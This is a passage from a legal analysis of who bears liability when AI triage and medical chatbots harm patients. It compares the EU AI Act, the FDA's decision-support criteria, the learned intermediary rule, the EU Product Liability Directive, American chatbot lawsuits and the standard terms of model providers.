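Under the AI Act, the provider is the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market. In the triage case, the application developer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the provider's sales material, instructions and technical documents. A provider therefore cannot promise a broader use in a brochure and rely on a narrower one in the manual.

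The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those for triaging emergency patients. Article 26 requires a deployer, such as a hospital, to follow the provider's instructions and assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee the system. According to the summary on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk page, *Article 26*, deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report risks and incidents. The Act preserves their duties under other laws, so a hospital that followed every instruction could still owe a patient compensation under national law.

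According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, an organisation becomes the provider, with all of a provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that connected an ordinary office chatbot to its emergency advice line would probably be changing the chatbot's purpose in this way. It would then have to do the same risk management, testing and documentation that the Act requires of a company selling a triage product.

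The original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider so that knowledge moves along with responsibility. Since the July amendments, this help expressly includes technical documents, access for testing, and information about known limitations and failure modes. Regulators will also be able to fine a company that refuses to help.

The original provider can avoid the duty to help, though, by clearly specifying that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A developer with a large legal department will presumably do so. A hospital that ignores this restriction is at fault, but it also becomes responsible for a system whose maker doesn't have to give it any information. A separate paragraph requires companies that supply a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing on what information and access they will provide, and it contains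 no such exception. It might therefore require a model developer to help an application developer even when the model's terms rule out high-risk uses, but the text is unclear on this.

None of this binds a hospital yet. The AI Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, but the July amendments postponed most of the high-risk rules, including Articles 25 and 26. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. A triage application could belong to both groups, since emergency triage is on the list and diagnostic software is usually a medical device, and its maker might well argue for the later date.

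Lawmakers wanted the delay largely because technical standards were missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private hospital could therefore use an unchanged application from 2026 for years without these duties applying.

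The articles will matter less outside health care. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary content moderation or code review, so neither article would usually apply to a platform or software firm that replaced its moderators or code reviewers with a model.

### Four conditions for staying outside device regulation

The United States has the most detailed rules on how a trained person's presence changes the maker's position. In 2016 Congress removed some clinical decision support software, meaning software that helps with decisions about patients, from the definition of a medical device. The FDA published new guidance on the exemption on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The guidance does not bind anyone, but the underlying statute does. To qualify, software must meet all four of these criteria:

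1. Its maker does not intend it to analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns from sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease to a health care professional.
4. It lets that professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, and the maker does not intend the professional to rely mainly on the software.

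Under the first two, whether software is a device depends on the data it takes in. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but a stream of readings from a glucose monitor is a pattern, so software that analyses it is a device. The FDA also counts software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of coughs or spoken sentences as a device, because it analyses a signal.

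Going by that example, a telephone triage tool that used only a typed list of symptoms could meet the first criterion, but one that analyzed the caller's voice for breathlessness probably could not. A developer who wants to avoid regulation therefore has a reason to leave out the feature that might have saved the woman on the night line.

The third criterion excludes software that advises patients or their carers directly. Such software is a device, although the FDA has chosen not to enforce the device rules for some low-risk products. Registered nurses count as professionals, so a tool that advised a triage nurse could qualify, provided it did not replace or direct the nurse's judgment.

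Before 2026, the FDA expected exempt software to offer a list of options instead of a single answer. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) explains that software giving a single answer still fails this criterion, but that the agency will not enforce the rules against it when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This policy can cover software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease, but not software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours.

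The fourth criterion comes closest to testing whether the human review is real. The FDA recommends that the maker state the software's purpose and intended users, list the information it needs, and describe in plain language how it works and how well it performed in tests. The software should also show the professional the relevant facts about the individual patient, including anything missing. In one example, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the criterion because doctors cannot see which information about the patient it used, what drove its recommendations, or whether the test cases resembled their own patients. It fails even though its makers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and its users have enough time to consider its advice.

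A product can fail the criterion because of time pressure, even when its maker explains everything. The FDA does not accept that a professional can independently review the basis of a recommendation when the decision is critical and urgent. It also considers how much the software automates, because people tend to accept a machine's output even when their own judgment would have been better. The agency calls this automation bias and expects it to increase when there is no time to think about other information. It also distinguishes following wrong advice from failing to act because the software gave no prompt.

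The FDA's examples suggest that little software used in emergencies is exempt. Software that uses a patient's heart tracing report and blood results to spot a possible heart attack is a device, even though it reports to a professional. So is an algorithm that uses a radiologist's findings to recommend moving a stroke patient to a specialist centre. Covington, a law firm, notes that the FDA has not defined "time-critical". The agency also said nothing specific about AI or about symptom checkers and health chatbots for the public, even though its commissioner had presented the change as a way to promote innovation.

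A product that fails the test can still be legal, but the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective, often before it goes on sale. The maker can still be sued if the product passes. But an exempt product may reach hospitals without any regulator having examined it, on the assumption that a professional will catch its mistakes.

### When the trained person has gone

Etkin and Joralemon separate two situations that lawyers often treat as one. In the first, AI assists the clinician, for instance by flagging a dangerous combination of drugs in a patient's record. The doctor decides what to do, and the learned intermediary rule may still protect the developer from claims that it failed to warn the patient. In the second, a chatbot advises the patient directly. There is no intermediary, so the reason for protecting the developer disappears and the developer owes the duty to warn to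 the patient. Courts have not settled whether the patient should sue for negligence, for a defective product or on some other basis.

The difference matters because patients are less able than doctors to catch an AI's mistakes. Etkin and Joralemon describe a test in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether a patient could take the Covid drug Paxlovid with verapamil, a blood pressure medicine. ChatGPT reported no interaction, but the combination can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. In another experiment, lay people could not reliably tell inaccurate AI answers from doctors' answers and trusted both about equally. The ChatGPT test dates from 2024 and current models are much better, but a patient still has little chance of noticing the mistakes that remain.

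Every rule in this group depends on the trained person. An off-label use is acceptable because a doctor chose it. A warning to the doctor is enough because the doctor will interpret it. The fourth FDA criterion requires a professional with time to disagree, and Article 26 requires the deployer to find competent overseers. A company that sells a product to replace that person cannot easily claim protections that courts and legislators created because the person was there.

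One reply is to keep a clinician somewhere in the process, which satisfies the rule but not always the reason for it. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026), a paper on AI and misdiagnosis, points out that the rule assumes the doctor can judge better than the manufacturer what a warning means for a patient. When a language model invents convincing evidence for its advice, a busy doctor may be less able than the developer to notice. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (2021) goes further and calls it a legal fiction that AI systems only advise, since clinicians are unlikely to catch most of the systems' errors in daily practice. The strength of both objections depends on the task. A pharmacist can look up a suggested drug interaction in a minute or two, but a nurse who sees only a written summary of a phone call cannot check how the caller sounded.

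The FDA's fourth criterion suggests a better way to decide who counts as an intermediary. A court could ask whether the person had the information, time and authority to reject the software's advice. If so, the court would have good reason to treat that person as the learned intermediary. If not, the situation is closer to the vaccine clinic, where a nurse was present but nobody made a decision about the individual child. American courts have not adopted this test for AI, and it would require them to look at how people worked instead of relying on job titles.

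Etkin and Joralemon also think that trained people may acquire a new duty because of chatbots they never chose. In a 2024 survey of 2,406 American adults, 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those had changed their medication because of its answers. Doctors already have to ask what patients are taking. Etkin and Joralemon argue that they should also ask about AI advice, and that not asking might eventually count as malpractice. Asking would take seconds, so this seems a reasonable precaution. But it would be strange if companies removed doctors from the conversation and the law then held doctors responsible for what their patients had heard. Requiring doctors to ask also does nothing for patients who follow a chatbot's advice and never see a doctor.

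### "Support only" on a product sold to save staff

Makers of medical AI have known for years that a clinician's presence protects them from liability. The law firm Crowell & Moring advised them in *Shifting Liability* (2020) to make clear in warnings, instructions and marketing that their products must not be used alone to decide a diagnosis, and that a physician should review every decision. It warned that makers could lose the learned intermediary defence if their products bypassed physicians. This advice was sensible for patients as well as makers, as long as hospitals kept their physicians.

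The label becomes doubtful when the same company sells the product as a way to employ fewer people. Suppose an advice line takes 480 calls in an eight-hour night, and the hospital keeps one nurse to approve the application's decisions, which leaves one minute per call. If the average call lasts five minutes, the nurse could listen to at most 96 of them, a fifth of the total, and could not follow a manual that required reviewing every call.

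A tool can save staff time and still be used as its label requires. One that writes up notes, for example, may save a nurse two minutes a call and leave every decision to the nurse. A fair test is whether a hospital that followed the label would still get the savings the maker promised. If it would, the hospital should be held responsible for ignoring the label. If the savings depend on ignoring the label, a court should treat unsupervised use as the intended use, or at least as one the maker foresaw.

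The hospital and the maker probably both deserve some of the blame in that case. The hospital is a professional buyer, it can work out the minutes available per call as well as the maker can, and it decided how many nurses to keep. The nurse deserves the least blame but may be the easiest to accuse. Stanford HAI, a research institute, reports that tools with a person in the loop may bring more liability to hospitals and practitioners, because lawyers can connect the error to the way that person used the tool.

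Tschider (2025), in *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries*, fears that the FDA's review may do little to make a device safer, and that courts may then reject injured patients' claims because they trust the regulator and the doctor to have caught the problem. The risk seems greatest where a product has a regulator's approval and a named reviewer, but neither the regulator nor the reviewer could have found the fault that caused the injury.

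### Three versions of the manual

How the view applies to the woman whom the application told to rest depends on what its developer wrote.

Suppose first that the manual required a registered nurse to listen to every call and make the final decision. The hospital did not follow it and, on this view, should answer for the patient's injury. Under the AI Act, the hospital would eventually face duties as a provider too, since changing the purpose of a high-risk system can count as a substantial modification. The developer could still be liable if it knew what the hospital was doing. If its software recorded nurses' approvals, and it kept charging for thousands of calls that no nurse had approved, it would struggle to argue that it had not foreseen unsupervised use.

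If the developer had instead sold the application to answer calls without a nurse or doctor, the hospital would have kept to the conditions, and this view would place the duty on the developer. In the United States, the application would be a medical device, and the developer could not use the learned intermediary rule because no nurse or doctor stood between the developer and the caller. The hospital could still be liable. In England, if it owed the caller a non-delegable duty, following the manual would be no defence, though the manual would matter more when the court divided the cost between the hospital and the developer.

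A cautious developer might choose a middle option and declare the application fit for non-urgent calls only. This condition cannot work on an open phone line, because nobody knows whether a call is urgent until someone has assessed the caller, which is the job the hospital bought the application to do. The woman's call could have passed for non-urgent, and the application treated it that way. A condition that users can follow only if they already know the right answer should not move responsibility away from the maker.

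The woman saw none of these documents and agreed to none of their conditions, though they may help her lawyer decide whom to sue.

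## The view that the duty passes to the maker: product liability

Product liability would give the woman on the night line a claim that does not depend on the manual. If she proved that the application was defective and that the defect harmed her, its maker would have to pay even if no one had been careless. Supporters can present this as a replacement for vicarious liability, which also made a hospital pay when it was not itself at fault.

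### Why the maker should pay

The economic argument starts from the fact that software repeats its mistakes. When a nurse misjudges a call, one caller suffers, and the next nurse may well get a similar call right, but an application that ignores how callers sound will do so on every call at every hospital that uses it. The developer built that judgment into every copy and can correct it for all users at once. In 1970 the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of accidents should generally fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. For a design fault in widely sold software, that will usually be the maker.

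The maker can also spread the cost. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued that such an injury can overwhelm the victim, while a manufacturer can insure against the risk and recover the premium through its prices. Traynor wrote only for himself, but the court adopted strict liability for defective products in 1963. If an application takes 10 million calls a year and its defects cause £5 million of injuries, the cost comes to 50p a call.

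The moral argument is about fairness. The caller did not choose the application, cannot inspect it and earns nothing from it, so it seems unfair for her to bear the loss while the company that sold it keeps the profit. The preamble to the European Union's new law on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), describes liability without fault as "the sole means of adequately addressing the problem of fair apportionment of risk". "Sole" is too strong, because a public fund could also spread the cost.

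Correcting a model once for everyone is difficult because fixing one error can cause another. A developer that retrains its model to catch breathless callers may make it send too many anxious callers to hospital. But a hospital that only rents the product cannot retrain it.

### What counts as a defect in a model that is sometimes wrong

American courts recognise defects of manufacture, design and warning. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its own design, like a bottle with a crack in it. Such defects are rare in software because copies are normally identical, though a hospital might receive a corrupted file or the wrong version. A wrong answer from a correctly installed model is usually not a manufacturing defect, because the model still matches its developer's design.

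A warning defect is a failure to disclose a risk that users would not otherwise know about. The developer could have warned hospitals that its application analyses only the caller's words, not the sound of her voice. That warning might have persuaded the hospital to keep a nurse on the line, but reading it to the woman at eleven at night would have done little to help her.

Most claims about AI therefore concern design, where the fault affects every copy. Courts use two main tests, and states differ over which applies:

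- Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect.
- Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm and the product was not reasonably safe without it.

In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court let claimants use either test. It also required the maker to justify its design once the claimant had shown that the design caused the injury.

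Suppose an application wrongly tells 2% of seriously ill callers to stay at home. Few callers have any expectation about that percentage, so the first test depends more on the kind of mistake. People would expect an application on a hospital's phone line to detect that a caller is struggling to speak, but probably not to detect a heart attack in someone who describes a mild stomach upset and sounds well.

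The second test depends on what a better design would have cost. Suppose that transferring callers who speak in fragments to a nurse would cost £300,000 a year and prevent six serious injuries, with losses averaging £200,000 each, or £1.2 million in total. A design without that safeguard would probably be defective. Other mistakes may look random, and perhaps nobody knows how to prevent them at a reasonable price. Patients harmed by those mistakes would recover nothing, so strict liability for design is much less strict than its name suggests.

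Neither test directly compares the application with a nurse. A maker could prove that its product makes half as many mistakes as the nurses did and still lose the case because a safer version was available.

An English judge went further in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001). Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions when doctors knew that some donated blood was infected but, for part of the period, could not tell which bags were. The judge held that the public was entitled to expect clean blood and refused to consider whether the authority could have avoided the risk. On that reasoning, even an unavoidable wrong answer might make a triage application defective. However, the public had not known about the infected blood, whereas most people now know that AI makes mistakes. The judge in *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about a broken hip implant, also rejected this strict approach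 and allowed courts to weigh a product's benefits and whether a safer design was practicable.

### Software under the new European Directive

The Directive replaces a 1985 law under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. It covers products first sold or used in the EU after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the original text, which had mistakenly set the date one day later. The old law continues to govern earlier products.

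Software now counts as a product whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially. According to the preamble, information is not a product. The Court of Justice of the EU had already reached that conclusion in *Krone* (2021), where a newspaper column mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice and had a skin reaction could not sue the publisher under product liability law.

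The maker of a triage application probably should not escape liability by arguing that it, like a newspaper, only supplied bad advice. A newspaper prints the same words for everyone, while the application processes what each caller says and produces a decision about her. The Directive expressly includes AI systems, and many of them produce only information, so exempting their output would leave the rule with little effect. No court has yet had to decide this under the new law.

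A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under Article 7 of the European Union's text, courts must consider the product's presentation, its foreseeable uses, its ability to keep learning and the needs of its intended users. If the product is meant to prevent damage, like the smoke alarm mentioned in the preamble, they must also consider whether it failed to do so. A patient's lawyer could argue that a triage application failed in the same way if it told someone having a heart attack to rest.

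Several other passages in the preamble favour patients. A maker cannot make a defective product safe by listing everything that might go wrong. A maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. A court may also find a product defective because it belongs to the same series as one already proven defective, which could matter a great deal when thousands of hospitals run the same software.

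### Updates and evidence

Makers of ordinary goods can often escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product left their control. Under the Directive, software stays within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. During that time, the manufacturer remains liable for defects that an update introduces and for defects that persist because it failed to supply a necessary safety update. It is also liable for defects introduced by another company's updates if it consented to them. An application developer that lets a model developer change the underlying model therefore cannot defend itself by pointing to successful tests from before the change.

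Some products launched before the cut-off will also come under the Directive at their next major revision, because a substantially modified product counts as new from the date of the change.

Proving a defect in a model would be hard if the developer kept all the evidence. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, Article 9 lets her ask the court to order the maker to disclose what it has, in an understandable form if necessary. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read a document. Article 10 then requires the court to presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

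1. The maker fails to disclose the evidence.
2. The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm that occurred.
3. The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

If the product is defective and the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must also presume that the defect caused the injury. In technically complex cases, a claimant who would otherwise find it excessively difficult to prove a defect, or its causal role, has to show only that it is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

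The presumption about safety rules will be less useful at first because the EU has postponed most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. It will become more useful once the law requires a triage product to keep logs, because missing logs will then count as a breach under the preamble.

### What the maker can still argue

The maker has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under the maker's control. The defence fails if testing would have revealed the model's mistake, even if nobody can explain why the model makes it. For example, a developer could have discovered that its application ignores laboured speech by playing it a few dozen recordings. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defence altogether.

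Another defence covers defects that arose because the product complied with a legal requirement. The maker would have to show that the requirement itself caused the defect, not just that the product complied with it.

No contract can limit or exclude the maker's liability to the injured person, and national law cannot cap it. A hospital's carelessness does not reduce her claim against the maker, although her own fault may. She normally has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Her right to claim expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

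### Which countries have adopted it

EU countries have to write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. By late summer, Reed Smith counted only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve more had draft laws, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no progress that the firm knew of. Januschewsky, an Austrian who builds software and writes about it, reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) that Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. On 4 December Austria still had no government bill before parliament. At least four of the 27 countries had therefore finished by early December, and others may have finished since Reed Smith's count.

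The delay makes a patient's case harder in countries that miss the deadline, because a patient generally cannot sue a private company under a directive alone. Courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a government that misses the deadline may owe compensation to people who lose out.

The new laws will also differ in places. Finland and Sweden, for instance, have proposed wording that may make it easier for claimants to rely on the presumptions for complex cases. Reed Smith questions whether the Directive allows this, since it mostly forbids countries from being stricter or more lenient than its text.

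### England's older law

In England, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products but defines a product as goods or electricity. Software built into a physical device can make the device defective. An application that a hospital uses over the internet is probably outside the Act, so a patient would have to prove negligence.

This distinction is hard to defend. A patient injured by a triage model could sue without proving fault if the company sold the model inside a bedside terminal, but she would have to prove fault if the company provided the same model over the phone. The Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law, began a review of the Act in 2025, and software is one of the main reasons.

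Northern Ireland will diverge from England in the meantime. According to CMS's *Transposition Time*, it must implement the EU Directive by the same December deadline as the member states. A caller in Belfast could then have a strict liability claim that a caller in Liverpool would lack, even if the same application gave them both the same advice.

### The American chatbot cases

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and judges have only begun to consider whether a chatbot is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to chatbots that play fictional characters on the app Character.AI. Garcia alleged that the app's human-like design was defective and caused his death. One of the company's defenses, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status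 as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, was that strict liability covers tangible goods, not software.

On 21 May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of the case to continue. At that stage the court had to assume that the allegations were true, so it decided only that the law might give Garcia a claim. Judge Anne Conway treated the app as a product for claims about faults in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed (quoted in Law360, *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). The defendants argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's words. The judge was not prepared to treat those words as speech at that point, because the defendants had not explained why text assembled by a language model should qualify.

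No court decided whether the app was defective. Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that, according to a filing of 7 January 2026, Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies had not disclosed the terms and the filings contained no admission of liability. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court then dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case.

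The ruling is influential but does not bind other courts. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that early wins like this may give claimants false hope. It also raises the possibility that such lawsuits could destroy the AI industry. A settlement is not evidence for either prediction, since companies settle weak claims as well as strong ones.

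California courts have brought a series of lawsuits against OpenAI together in San Francisco as the ChatGPT product liability cases. The best known is *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025 by the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to encourage emotional dependence and failed to warn users of the danger. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death and says the teenager broke its terms of use. Families and users filed seven more suits that November. All of these are allegations, and a court that accepts ChatGPT as a product would still have to decide whether the design was defective and caused the harm.

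Judge Conway's distinction between an app's design and its ideas would also matter in a triage case. "Rest and ring your doctor in the morning" is an expression, and a patient who complained only about those words might lose. She would have a stronger claim if she complained that the developer built an application that cannot detect breathlessness in her voice, has no step for consulting a nurse and gives a definite answer when one isn't justified.

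Federal law can be a further obstacle to claims over medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that it blocks most state claims about the safety of devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review. Most medical software reaches the market by easier routes, which generally give its maker less protection from such claims.

Two Senate bills from 2025 would take federal law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court. The RISE Act, from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from lawsuits over errors made while a professional was using their AI, if they had published enough about how it works. Neither appears to have become law. The RISE Act would not protect the developer of the night line's application, because no professional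 was using it.

### Who is the maker when one product sits on another?

A triage application combines the work of at least two companies. Under the Directive, the application developer is the manufacturer of the whole product and is liable for defects in any component it built in, including a rented model. The model developer is also liable if a defect in the model made the application defective. When both are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either company and leave them to divide the cost.

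The model developer has a defence if the fault lies in the design of the finished product. Suppose the application developer converted each call to text and sent only the text to the model. The model would never have received the sound of the caller's breathing, and its developer could fairly say the application was badly designed. The defence would be weaker if the model had received the recording and described a gasping caller as comfortable.

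It may also be difficult to call a general-purpose model defective. The public can expect a triage product to recognise an emergency, but it is less clear how safe they can expect a model to be at any one task when people use it for poetry, tax questions and programming. In practice, the main target of claims will probably be the application developer, which is often a smaller company than the model's developer.

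*Garcia* shows how an American court might extend liability beyond the company that releases a product. Google had not released Character.AI, but the court found it plausible that Google was liable as the maker of a component. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating it into a product and the integration made the product defective. Garcia alleged that the underlying model began at Google and that Google supplied computing services without which the app could not have existed. The court indicated that using technology similar to what Google had made public would not have been enough. A developer that rents out its model on standard terms therefore seems less exposed to liability than one whose engineers help a customer build a triage service.

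The hospital could also become a maker. The Directive treats a company as the manufacturer if it presents itself as such by putting its own name on a product, or if it develops a product for its own use. A hospital that built its own triage service on a rented model would meet the second condition. Merely using someone else's software does not make the user a manufacturer. Januschewsky gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT and is still liable for mistakes in them. American courts mostly regard hospitals as providers of services, so hospitals are seldom strictly liable for the products they use in treatment.

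### Losses that product liability leaves out

The view works best for bodily injury. The Directive protects only people, not companies, and only against certain kinds of harm.

| Loss | Does it give a claim under the Directive? |
|---|---|
| Heart damage, and the wages lost because of it | Yes |
| Medically recognised damage to psychological health | Yes |
| Deleted family photographs | Yes, if restoring them costs money |
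| A firm's corrupted customer database | No |
| Money lost without any injury or damage to property | No |
| A leak of personal data | Not by itself, but data protection law may give one |

This leaves most failures in code review outside the Directive. If an AI reviewer misses a security hole and thieves empty a company's bank account, the company has no claim under these rules. American courts reach a similar result through the economic loss rule, which normally requires a claimant who has lost only money to rely on a contract. The result would be different if the same hole let someone disable a patient's insulin pump.

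Financial products have the same problem. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), the bank JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes, and the Directive would not shift those losses to the bank. In content moderation, a teenager who became ill after a model failed to remove abusive posts might have suffered a covered injury, but would still have to show that the public was entitled to expect the model to remove them.

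In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that could have helped with some of these losses. It would have made it easier to prove fault in claims under national law, including claims against organisations that use AI, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law in October 2026, while the centre-right replied that the AI Act is enough. That reply is weak on compensation, because the AI Act mainly regulates how companies make and use their systems and does not entitle an injured person to damages.

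### Could strict liability keep out a safer product?

The most serious objection is that makers could pay more compensation than hospitals do, even if their products cause fewer injuries. Suppose that nurses on a line with a million calls a year make 200 mistakes that cause serious harm, and that courts would find negligence in 80 of them. At £100,000 each, the hospital pays £8 million. An application then replaces the nurses and makes only 100 such mistakes. Its maker would pay £10 million if it were liable for all of them. That adds £2 per call in compensation, so a hospital might keep the nurses even though the application would halve the number of injuries.

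Ryan Abbott, an American law professor, proposed a way round this in 2018. Once a maker has shown that its machine is safer than a person, courts would judge the machine's mistakes by the ordinary rules of negligence. This would remove the penalty for replacing people with safer machines. It would also make claims harder for patients just as machines took over most of the work and left them no nurse to sue.

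The history of childhood vaccines gives the objection some support. In the 1980s, several American companies stopped making them after a wave of lawsuits, although the vaccines prevented far more harm than they caused. In 1986 Congress limited lawsuits against the makers and set up a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, to compensate injured children without requiring proof of fault. Vaccines were unusual because they sold at low prices and a few rare injuries led to very large claims, but a cheap triage service might be similar.

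The example of the million calls also assumes that every mistake counts as a defect, but neither the American design tests nor the Directive requires this. If courts found a defect in only 60 of the application's 100 harmful mistakes, its maker would pay £6 million, less than the hospital paid for its nurses. Even if the maker paid £10 million, the hospital would gain from switching as long as the application saved more than £2 a call in wages. The extra money would go to injured patients who got nothing when the nurses answered the phone.

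A maker may still be unable to predict which mistakes a court will call defects, and its insurer may then charge as though all of them were. Clear technical standards would probably do more to solve this than a weaker liability rule, because the maker could design and price its product around a known level of safety.

### The night line under product law

Suppose the woman lives in an EU country that has adopted the Directive, and the application went on sale after 8 December 2026. Her lawyer would ask the court for the recording of her call, the logs and the developer's test results. If the developer withheld them, the court would have to presume a defect. If the developer handed them over, they might show that it had never tested the application on callers who say they aren't short of breath but are struggling to speak. A court could then readily decide that the public is entitled to expect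 better from software that answers a hospital's phone.

The developer would say that the hospital should have kept a nurse on the line. This would not reduce what the developer owed the injured woman, though the developer might recover some of the money from the hospital under national law.

Her greatest difficulty might be getting paid. The application developer is a small company, and if it has too little insurance, she may need to prove that the model was defective to recover money from the model developer. If both companies are outside the EU, she could claim against an importer or a representative they appointed there. If all of them are insolvent, the Directive allows her country to compensate her from a fund but does not require it to have one.

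In England she would probably have to go back to a negligence claim, unless the Law Commission's review leads to a change in the 1987 Act. In the United States she could argue that the application's design was defective, and *Garcia* would help her answer the objection that software is not a product. She would probably have to show that a better design was feasible, which should not be too hard, since the nurses the application replaced used to listen for breathlessness.

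## The view that the parties should settle it by contract

A hospital and its suppliers can agree in their contracts who tests the product, who supervises it and who pays if it hurts someone. On this view, the law should mostly enforce what they agreed, because they know the product and its use better than a judge who hears about them years later.

The economist Ronald Coase gave the classic argument in 1960. If bargaining costs little and both sides are well informed, they will give each task to whoever can do it at the lowest cost, regardless of who is liable by default. Suppose a hospital could pay nurses $300,000 a year to listen for breathless callers, or the application developer could add a feature that detects laboured speech for $90,000. If the hospital were liable, it would pay the developer to add the feature, and if the developer were liable, it would add the feature at its own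 expense. Callers would get the same protection in both cases, and liability would affect only who paid for it.

A contract can also price risk. If the phone line has a 2% chance each year of a mistake that costs $3 million, the expected cost is $60,000 a year. A developer that charges $240,000 a year could take on that risk by raising its fee to about $300,000, plus something for the uncertainty. If the hospital's insurer would cover the same risk for $50,000, the hospital should keep the risk and pay the developer the lower fee. A court dividing the blame afterwards would not normally consider who had the cheaper insurance.

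Model developers have a particularly good reason to want a limit on their liability. One that earns $40,000 a year from the application developer would lose money on average if it accepted the whole $60,000 risk. It has never visited the hospital and does not know how many nurses work there. If it had to accept unlimited liability for every use of its model, it might charge people who use the model to write poems for the risks of those who use it to run emergency lines, or refuse to supply hospitals at all.

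Contracts can also be more exact than negligence law. A hospital could require the developer to provide test results on recorded calls, give a month's notice before changing the model and keep logs for seven years. If the developer then changed the model without notice, the hospital would only have to prove that it did so, not that a reasonable developer would have behaved differently.

### What the standard terms provide

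Companies could write contracts like these, but most application developers start from the model developer's standard terms. OpenAI's customers sign its Services Agreement. OpenAI issued one version in May 2025 and updated it that December, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, add rules for particular products and override the agreement where the two conflict.

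Businesses that build on Anthropic's Claude models accept Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which ConductAtlas dates to 17 June 2025. Those terms incorporate Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, whose current version took effect on 12 November 2026. The policy bans some uses and requires safeguards for others.

The table compares the two companies. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's losses from certain claims. The OpenAI entries come from the May 2025 agreement unless they carry another date.

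| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who must evaluate the outputs? | The customer | The customer |
| Who must supply human review? | The customer decides where it is appropriate, but must supply it for high-risk uses (November 2026) | The customer, who must oversee agents in a way that suits the task (November 2026) |
| May customers use the model for medical advice? | Yes, if a qualified person reviews the advice first (November 2026) | OpenAI does not intend its services for diagnosis or treatment (November 2026) |
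| What does the developer warrant? | Nothing about accuracy | That the service matches its documentation, but not that outputs are accurate |
| How much can the customer recover? | The last 12 months' fees | The last 12 months' fees, or more if OpenAI was grossly negligent or acted wilfully |
| Which claims against the customer does the developer cover? | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
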